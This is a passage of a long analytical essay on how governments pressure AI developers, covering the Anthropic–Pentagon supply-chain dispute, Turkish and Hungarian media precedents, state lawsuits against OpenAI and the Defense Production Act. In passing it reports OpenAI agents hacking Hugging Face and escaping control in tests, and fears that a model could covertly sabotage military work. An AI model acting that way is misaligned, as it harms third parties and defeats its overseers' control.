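The case for the Pentagon rests on democratic accountability and does not depend on Hegseth's language. Voters elect the president, and Congress passes the laws that limit what the armed forces may do. Congress can change those laws if they are too weak for AI. A company that writes its own limits into a contract shifts some of that decision from elected officials to executives whom voters cannot remove. Many of Anthropic's supporters would worry if someone else had the same power. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk, who held no elected office, refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink coverage for a drone attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea.

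The practical objection to Anthropic's limits is that commanders need to know a tool will work before they plan around it. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic had never stopped an operation, and Amodei later confirmed that it had no objection to that one. But a planner could reasonably dislike not knowing in advance whether the company would object.

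Language models add a further worry because nobody can fully inspect them. Huamani's *Judge* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot check it like a piece of hardware. Anthropic trains Claude to hold certain values, so a buyer could fear that a future version would covertly act on the company's objections during military work. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave this operational uncertainty too little weight. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not keep control over lawful uses of a critical system.

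These arguments make a good case for buying from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so his company could not have vetoed anything for long. But the word "lawful" settles less than it appears to. The executive branch's own lawyers initially decide what the law allows, often in secret, and in a backsliding democracy they may answer to the ruling party. The Pentagon's principle works well when courts and Congress do their jobs, but if they don't, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left. Even that check is unreliable, because the next supplier may agree.

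### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth's decision of 3 March relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems, and the company challenged its designation under that law in federal court in California. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers over government supply chains, but challenges to decisions under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

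In California, Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August without a trial. She considered three questions about the company's free speech claim. First, Amodei's public arguments about military AI were clearly protected speech. Second, the government did not dispute that its response would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Third, Lin found that the speech was a substantial motive for that response, relying on the officials' own words, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

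The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Amodei had kept quiet. Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years without any official recording a security concern, and the private negotiations had stayed polite.

Lin also held that the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic, because a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is doing neither. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, because the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive already corrupted. Lin replied that the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install it. She also found procedural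 failures. Hegseth had not described milder options to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the rules assigned it to the intelligence under secretary.

Anthropic won part of its case, but Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps.

The designation under the 2018 law remained in effect. Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had no power over that exclusion, which was before the Washington court, so the announcement did not defy Lin's ruling.

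The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend that exclusion during the case. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

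Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took a much broader view of what counts as a risk. The 2018 law covers the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that Congress meant hostile acts, but Katsas gave the verb a neutral meaning, roughly to control something skilfully. Katsas wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported the company in court.

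The majority also pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had found that in one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The limits on military use of the government version were only written terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

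On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation. This directly contradicts Lin's reading of the dispute. Michael's friendly email supports the majority, since it shows that he cared about the terms and would have signed if he got them. But it also undermines the claim that the company was dangerous. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned in March whether refusing a contract term is speech at all, while accepting that the designation was obviously meant as punishment.

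Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to count as a risk. Almost any licence term could then make a contractor a risk, because licence terms restrict use.

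Henderson's reading seems better because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and the majority's version would turn a security law into a way of settling contract disputes. The majority is more convincing when it doubts that judges should tell the military which software to trust in wartime. But the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without calling its maker a security risk.

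Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

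### Declining to buy and punishing

Lin repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and her orders never required it to buy Claude. The measures against Anthropic went from ordinary purchasing decisions to a boycott:

| Measure | Whom it bound | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own purchases | The Pentagon | Nobody disputed the right to do this |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors working on its systems | Upheld 2–1, rehearing requested |
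| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers to the military's national security systems | Unlawful |
| Trump's order to stop using Claude | Every federal agency | Unlawful for agencies to carry out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Unlawful, and the government conceded that no law authorised it |

The exclusion is the hardest of these to classify. If the Pentagon only stops buying Claude, the model can still enter Pentagon systems through a contractor's product, so a department that distrusts Claude needs a way to keep contractors from using it. Lin answered that ordinary contracting rules already offer ways to handle a risky subcontractor, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem.

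The two broadest measures have no such defence. A housing regulator does not need to drop a chatbot because its maker refuses to support autonomous weapons, and the military gains nothing if a firm that makes its uniforms stops using Claude for payroll. These measures make sense mainly as a warning to others. At a hearing in July, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

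This and Trump's description of the company as radical and left-wing were the clearest signs of partisan motive. But the demand that started the quarrel concerned military access and applied to every supplier, and neither Trump nor Hegseth is known to have asked Anthropic to change what Claude tells the public about politics. The administration also kept working with the company. By April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it. That looks more like punishment for public defiance than an attempt to take over the company for the party. Still, other developers could see that they too might be punished for defying the government in public, whatever the subject.

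### What the other developers did

Hegseth had told Amodei he had plenty of other suppliers who never raised such concerns. Musk's xAI had agreed that month to allow all lawful uses of its Grok model on classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company publicly opposed Anthropic's designation. But OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, and the published limits largely referred to existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance.

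The Pentagon therefore accepted a supplier that named the same two dangers, which weakens any claim that it could not tolerate such concerns. But OpenAI's limits could change if the government changed its weapons policy, while Anthropic's would have stayed in place.

Google signed a classified agreement in April that reportedly allows use for any lawful government purpose. The contract is said to discourage the two disputed uses but give the company no veto. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers and filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

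Anthropic was thus the holdout, the one firm that kept its terms while its rivals gave way, and at least one rival gained from its refusal within a day. Government money alone does not explain why the others agreed. All four companies had received Pentagon awards of up to $200 million in mid-2025, which were small compared with their sales:

| Developer | The full award as a share of one year's revenue | Other federal business |
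|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 1.4%, at its annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 | Sales through defence contractors |
| OpenAI | At most 1%, at over $20 billion annualised at the end of 2025 | ChatGPT for agencies at a nominal $1 |
| Google | About 0.05% of Alphabet's revenue of over $400 billion in 2025 | Cloud and office software |
| xAI | No reliable revenue figure | Its parent, SpaceX, had about $22 billion in government contracts in 2024 |

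The award amounts were ceilings, so actual payments may have been lower. Anthropic had also agreed in August 2025 to supply all three branches of government for $1. Compared with the Hungarian newspapers, these developers hardly depended on state money. Musk's company is the exception, because its rocket business relies on state money.

The threat to Anthropic came instead from losing private business. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it. Officials pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin replied that her injunction was by then holding back the measures.

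Before any court could act, more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. An unnamed source in the contracting industry told Kelley that firms now feared losing work over their "past corporate decisions or public stances". After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which would go further than the exclusion requires.

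Claude had been the only AI model integrated into the Pentagon's classified systems, which is why Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to remove it. Michael said in May that the department would "never again" rely on one model. Buying from several suppliers is sensible, but it also makes it easier for the department to punish the next one that refuses a demand.

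## Taxes, fines and selective investigations

Cancelling contracts hurts only companies that sell to the government or its contractors, but tax offices, prosecutors and consumer-protection agencies can reach all the others. Nearly every large company does something they could challenge. Tax law on the sale of a subsidiary is open to argument, for example, and a safety promise made to millions of customers will probably turn out false for some of them. An official can therefore hurt a company by investigating it more closely than its rivals, without inventing an offence.

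Selective investigations make it easier for a government to deny a political motive. The offence may be real and the inspectors honest, and a minister can say that nobody is above the law. Rivals that committed the same offence will still notice which company was investigated.

Outsiders can sometimes detect biased enforcement by counting who is investigated. Suppose ten broadcasters have made the same tax error, four of them criticise the government, and inspectors audit only three, all of them critics. Only four of the 120 possible groups of three broadcasters consist entirely of critics, so inspectors choosing at random would audit three critics about once in 30 times. This method hardly works with AI developers because there are so few of them. If there are five and officials investigate the one that has annoyed the president, a random choice would produce the same result one time in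 five.

### The Doğan group in Turkey

Aydın Doğan owned Turkey's largest media group, which included the newspapers *Hürriyet*, *Milliyet* and *Posta* and the television channels Kanal D and CNN Türk. In 2008 his outlets covered corruption allegations that embarrassed Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's largest media group Doğan sold to Demirören* reports that Erdoğan told his party's supporters to stop buying the group's newspapers.

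The tax demands came in 2009, when inspectors objected to how the group had treated the sale of a 25 per cent stake in its television business to the German publisher Axel Springer. Accounts of the amount differ, but even the lowest was large enough to threaten the group's survival. DW Akademie's *Can Dundar on the collapse of media in Turkey* puts it at $2.5 billion, The World (2017) at $3.3 billion, and the Stockholm Center for Freedom at about $4.5 billion. The accounts probably differ because some count only the largest penalty and others add further demands and interest.

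Doğan announced that he would sell five newspapers to Axel Springer, but the sale did not go through. In 2011 he used a general tax amnesty to settle for much less than the tax office had demanded. The same year he sold *Milliyet*, for $48 million, and *Vatan* to the Demirören family, who were close to the government. Can Dündar, a *Milliyet* columnist at the time, told DW Akademie that the new owner called the columnists together on his first day and said he did not want to read a line against Erdoğan.

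In 2018 Demirören bought most of Doğan's remaining media outlets, including *Hürriyet*. BirGün's *The Doğan Media Group sold to pro-government media company* puts the price at $1.25 billion, though other reports give a lower figure. The Reuters Institute notes that credit from a state bank helped to pay for the purchase, and that dismissals and openly pro-government coverage followed. It adds that Doğan's outlets had become less able to criticise the government before the sale. The tax demand changed the coverage even though the tax office never collected most of the money.

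Outsiders cannot easily tell how much tax the group owed. Doğan was a powerful businessman with interests well beyond the media, and tax lawyers could argue either side of the technical dispute over the Axel Springer sale. The case for a political motive rests on the size of the demand and Erdoğan's call for a boycott. DW's *Turkey's media now have a single owner*, an opinion piece, describes a wider pattern in which the government wears owners down and loyal businessmen buy their outlets with money from state contracts. Russian authorities similarly used tax and fraud cases against NTV's owner, Vladimir Gusinsky.

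### Hungary's advertising tax

Hungary's parliament changed the law itself, which required no inspector and no accusation. In June 2014 it taxed advertising revenue in steps, starting at zero on the first 500 million forints a year and rising to 40 per cent on anything above 20 billion. It later raised the top rate to 50 per cent. RTL Klub, the German-owned market leader in television, was the only broadcaster large enough to pay the top rate. In mid-2015 parliament replaced the steps with a flat rate of 5.3 per cent above 100 million forints. The table applies both versions to two imaginary broadcasters:

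| Yearly advertising revenue | Tax under the 2014 rates | Tax under the 2015 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion forints | 0.35 billion (4.3%) | 0.42 billion (5.2%) |
| 25 billion forints | 5.05 billion (20.2%) | 1.32 billion (5.3%) |

The tax applied to revenue, so at the 2014 rates the larger broadcaster would have owed more than its entire profit if its profit margin was 15 per cent. Companies that had made no profit in 2013 could also deduct part of their earlier losses, which helped RTL's main rival, TV2.

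The government said large media companies should contribute more to the budget, and it had already imposed special taxes on banks and telecom firms. Before the tax passed, some Hungarian media executives interviewed for *Capturing Them Softly* (Lehóczki, Mong and colleagues, 2013) thought an earlier version was meant to lower the price of TV2 for a friendly buyer. One called it "a carrot and stick approach" that would make private companies feel dependent. WAN-IFRA, the world association of newspaper publishers, reported that parliament also barred both channels from collecting fees from cable companies.

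RTL's evening news had been fairly tame before the tax passed, and it began to investigate the government seriously afterwards. The threat no longer deterred RTL once the government had carried it out, because RTL had little left to lose by being critical. *End of the Orbán era* (CEETV, 2026) reports that many people saw the tax as an attempt to weaken RTL because of its independent news, but this gets the order of events partly wrong.

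RTL also complained to the European Commission, which opened an inquiry in March 2015, shortly before parliament adopted the flat rate. The Commission ruled in 2016 that the original tax had illegally favoured smaller companies, but the EU's courts overturned that decision in 2019 and 2021, holding that a country may tax larger revenues at higher rates. Parliament cut the rate to zero in July 2019, and RTL was still independent when Viktor Orbán lost power in April 2026. Doğan was far less able to resist because its other Turkish businesses also needed the government's goodwill.

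### Where AI developers are exposed

OpenAI has an unusual weak point because the nonprofit that appoints its board, the OpenAI Foundation, is exempt from tax. In April 2025, a day after Harvard rejected the administration's demands about admissions, hiring and other matters, Trump suggested the university should lose its tax exemption. In May he announced, "We are going to be taking away Harvard's Tax Exempt Status." The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did not announce a revocation in the following months, but Harvard had to plan for the possibility.

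A 1998 federal law makes it a crime for the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, but the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad immunity for official acts weakens this protection. The IRS must also examine an organisation and hear its appeal before revoking its tax exemption, and the organisation can then go to court.

Losing its tax-exempt status would hurt the OpenAI Foundation mainly when it sold shares. If it sold $10 billion of stock that had cost it almost nothing, the 21 per cent federal corporate tax would take about $2.1 billion that could have gone to charity. The foundation would keep its right to appoint OpenAI's board. The IRS could make a credible case for revocation, because critics of OpenAI's restructuring, many of them on the left, have long complained that the charity served private investors. Google, Meta and xAI are not controlled by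 charities, so the IRS could not threaten them in this way.

Copyright law exposes all the developers to lawsuits. Authors and newspapers say that OpenAI and Microsoft illegally copied their work to train models, and the companies say this was fair use. Both sides have asked a federal judge in New York to decide this without a trial, and he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the maximum reserved for wilful copying, so damages for 100,000 works could range from $75 million to $15 billion. Grok's makers face similar claims, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Private plaintiffs control these cases, which makes them hard for a government to use against a developer. They give politicians more scope to offer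 favours, because Congress could pass a bill to rescue the whole industry, and a president could offer to support it.

Antitrust cases give the federal government more direct control. The Justice Department has won two monopoly cases against Google, over search and online advertising, and officials whom the president can dismiss decide whether to settle or seek harsher remedies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also studied the investments that tie OpenAI to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. Agencies like these can offer or withhold leniency for years without filing a new case.

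### Inquiries into what chatbots say about politics

In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had given answers he considered unfair to Trump. A conservative campaign group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three ranked Trump last and one refused to answer.

*Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, sets out Bailey's theory that because the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, a biased answer may deceive consumers under state law. Bailey asked the companies for internal records on how they select and censor their models' inputs, including anything that explained Trump's ranking. He also warned that they might lose federal protection from lawsuits, though a state attorney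 general has no power to remove it.

Bailey (2025) carelessly told Microsoft that its Copilot was one of the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, although his own press release named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. He asked for "voluntary compliance" and did not issue a subpoena. Missouri is not known to have sued any of the four companies over the chatbots' answers.

Bailey's broader complaint has some support. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that put political questions to leading models. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and even Grok leaned left on average, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. A company that promises neutrality and sells a slanted product may well be misleading its customers. But Bailey started from unflattering answers about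 one politician instead of testing a range of questions on both parties, and no agency can check a judgement about who is worst on antisemitism the way it can check a drug dose.

Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, note that Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to suppress posts. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that Republicans were making opposite demands. Representative Jim Jordan was seeking records from 16 technology companies about possible censorship of AI, while Bailey was in effect complaining that the models had not been censored enough.

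On 1 July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems' answers and alleged political bias, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Two days earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed the president to dismiss the commission's members at will. A public consultation is a much fairer way to begin than Bailey's letters, and it applies to every developer. The danger is in later enforcement, when officials whom the president can fire would decide which answers count as biased.

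### The states that sued OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans, which Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says gives the issue "a notable partisan cast". Florida's Republican attorney general had already sued in June, and Texas's, also a Republican, sued on 23 October. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November, bringing the total to nine Republicans and two Democrats.

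The eight suits argue mainly that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite warnings from whistleblowers, guardrails that users can easily get around, and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. They also cite OpenAI's own account of a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

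OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its complaint about being singled out deserves a proper answer, because how officials treat comparable firms is the best evidence of their motive. They have in fact pursued others:

- In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google and xAI, about chatbots that harm children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)).
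- Kentucky sued the companion service Character.AI before any state sued OpenAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports.
- Meta settled similar claims about children and social media with nearly every state in August 2026, for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

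OpenAI is also an obvious first target because, according to the lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Most of the plaintiffs may be Republican only because Republicans were ready to file first, since 42 states, led by Democratic New York, are still investigating the company. None of the reported demands concerns ChatGPT's political answers. The most ambitious is that courts stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. That is a lot to demand under a consumer-protection law, but it favours no party.

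California's case followed the ordinary order of an investigation. Bonta announced an inquiry in August, and in late September he served an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the company's profits from the conduct, and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. One misleading statement could count as a single violation, or as a million violations worth $2.5 billion if each of a million users counts separately.

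The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He may be right, but outsiders do not know how often other companies' agents have escaped. If only the company that reports its failures gets sued, other companies will report fewer of theirs.

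Texas's lawsuit against OpenAI is the hardest case to interpret. When Attorney General Ken Paxton sued, he was running for the US Senate, and Elon Musk, whose Grok competes with ChatGPT, was financing his campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). In 2023 Paxton investigated Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after it embarrassed Musk's social network X. In 2025 a federal appeals court left in place an order blocking that investigation as probable retaliation.

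On the other hand, Paxton's allegations about harmful advice and addicted children, summarised in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, resemble those of nine other states. He had also won settlements of well over $1 billion each from Meta and Google. The suit could have merit even if he filed it partly to please a donor. His motive would be clearer if we knew whether he will pursue Grok over similar complaints. His settlement demands would also be evidence, because a company under pressure may promise things that no judge would have ordered.

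### Proving that an investigation is political

American law makes selective prosecution very hard to prove. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants must show that prosecutors had a discriminatory purpose and did not charge similar people whom they could have charged. They need some evidence of both before a judge will let them see the government's files. The defendants in *Armstrong* showed that in all 24 crack cocaine cases closed by the local public defender in a year, the accused was black. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough because they had not identified comparable white suspects whom prosecutors had declined to charge.

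The standard example of a successful selective-enforcement claim is Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886), in which San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to nearly all of some 80 others. With five AI developers, no company could show a pattern that large, and each could say that its models and safeguards differ from the others'.

Speaking out does not help much either. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted only men who told it they were refusing to register for the draft, or whom others had reported. The Supreme Court allowed this, although hundreds of thousands of men who had quietly failed to register were not prosecuted. OpenAI's disclosures put the company in a similar position to the men who spoke out.

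A company can also claim that officials punished it for its speech, as Anthropic successfully argued before Judge Lin. In criminal cases, this claim usually fails if prosecutors had reasonable grounds for the charge. William Moore, who ran a company that made mail-scanning machines, lobbied against the Postal Service's plans in the 1980s and was then charged with fraud. A judge threw out the case for lack of evidence. When Moore sued the investigators, the Supreme Court held in 2006 that he had to prove there had been no reasonable grounds to charge him.

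The best evidence of bias therefore tends to come from officials who boast. A claim of bias is unlikely to succeed against an attorney general who says nothing about politics and finds a real violation. Even an investigation that finds nothing costs the target money. Bailey also investigated Media Matters over its report on X, but dropped the case after his office found no evidence that Media Matters had broken Missouri law, according to MediaPost's *Missouri AG Drops Investigation Of Media Matters*. Timing can add to the cost. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI as it prepared to go public, when investors pay close attention to legal risks.

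### Special taxes on AI companies

There are serious reasons for a special tax on AI companies. Taxes on wages and personal income bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and that money would shrink if AI replaced many workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of their models. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a "robot tax" on large companies that automate jobs. Others propose that the public hold shares in the developers instead.

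The risk that a tax will be used to punish a particular company depends on the tax's design, as it did in Hungary. Suppose a legislature taxes AI revenue above $40 billion a year at 20 per cent. A developer earning $50 billion would pay $2 billion, and a rival earning $35 billion would pay nothing. If the larger developer had offended the government, the threshold would look like a punishment, even though the law was written in general terms. A flat 3 per cent tax on all AI revenue would cost the two companies $1.5 billion and $1.05 billion, and lawmakers could not raise the rate for one without raising it for the other.

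American courts have been stricter than European ones about this kind of tax, at least when it falls on the press. In 1934 Louisiana, then dominated by Senator Huey Long, put a 2 per cent tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Twelve of the 13 papers it covered opposed Long. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1936. In 1983 the Court rejected a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell mostly on a few large newspapers, even though it found no sign of a bad motive. An AI developer could argue that courts should strike down a tax aimed at its chatbot's answers for the same reasons. But it is unsettled whether judges would treat a chatbot like a newspaper, particularly if the tax also covered programming tools and other business software.

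## Emergency powers, compelled service and control of computing power

Taxes and investigations can make it expensive to refuse a government, but a company can still refuse. Other laws remove that choice by letting officials order a company to supply a product, run the company themselves, or redirect the chips and electricity it depends on. Most countries have such laws because a government fighting a war or an epidemic can't wait for suppliers to negotiate.

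In the United States, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Officials can use it to put government orders first, to compel contracts and allocate goods, and to demand information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. Surveillance laws oblige companies to help officials reach people's communications. Courts have not decided whether any of these laws lets officials commandeer an AI model, so the answers in this table are rough:

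| Power | Supply a model? | Retrain it? | Hand over the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | Yes, if the company already sells it | Probably not | No |
| DPA compelled contract or allocation | Arguably, even without the company's usual limits | Arguably, but the case is weaker | Doubtful |
| DPA information demand | No | No | Probably not, though it covers facts about them |
| IEEPA | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
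| Surveillance order | No, but it can reach users' conversations | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. In 1953 it let four of the original seven titles expire, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers. Suppose a chip company can deliver 1,000 processors a week and has promised them all to AI developers. If the Pentagon places a priority order for 300, the developers have to share the other 700. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies use such orders regularly, including for software. A priority order for an AI model would give the government faster access to the same product that other customers buy. A company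 may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president can require any capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the 1950s but has barely used allocation since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting the need in other ways would cause real hardship (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks up to a year in prison.

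In 2023 the Biden administration used the information power to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs, how they protected their weights, and the results of safety tests. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, found that the main legal objections to this requirement were weak, though Republicans called it overreach and Trump revoked the executive order that imposed it in January 2025. A ruling party could use the same power to find out how a developer trains its model to answer political questions.

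Presidents of both parties have stretched the Defense Production Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes it as a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries. Biden used it for clean energy and Trump for natural gas. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest money went to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* already makes a left-wing case for using it on AI companies, arguing that only the state is strong enough to match them.

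### What Hegseth threatened in February 2026

Hegseth raised the Act at his meeting with Amodei on 24 February. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that officials threatened to use the software even if the company didn't agree. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) describes a threat "to force the safeguards' removal". Neither account makes clear whether the threat was to delete contract terms or to retrain Claude. When the company refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk instead, and no order under the Act is publicly known.

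Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. An official can consistently believe that a product is indispensable and its maker unreliable, but the government would still have had trouble defending both threats in court. Its own risk finding would have been the company's best evidence against an order to keep supplying Claude.

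The threat did at least address the planners' worry that a supplier might object in a crisis. Trump later issued a memorandum, part of which is classified, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI faster and, in the words of The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, "never let a vendor pull the plug".

What the law allows depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contract limits, it could argue that the weights were the same and only the terms of sale differed. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the order would demand a new product. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the wording on allocation somewhat favors the government. An order would mostly have affected future versions, since Anthropic had no access to the copies the Pentagon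 was already running.

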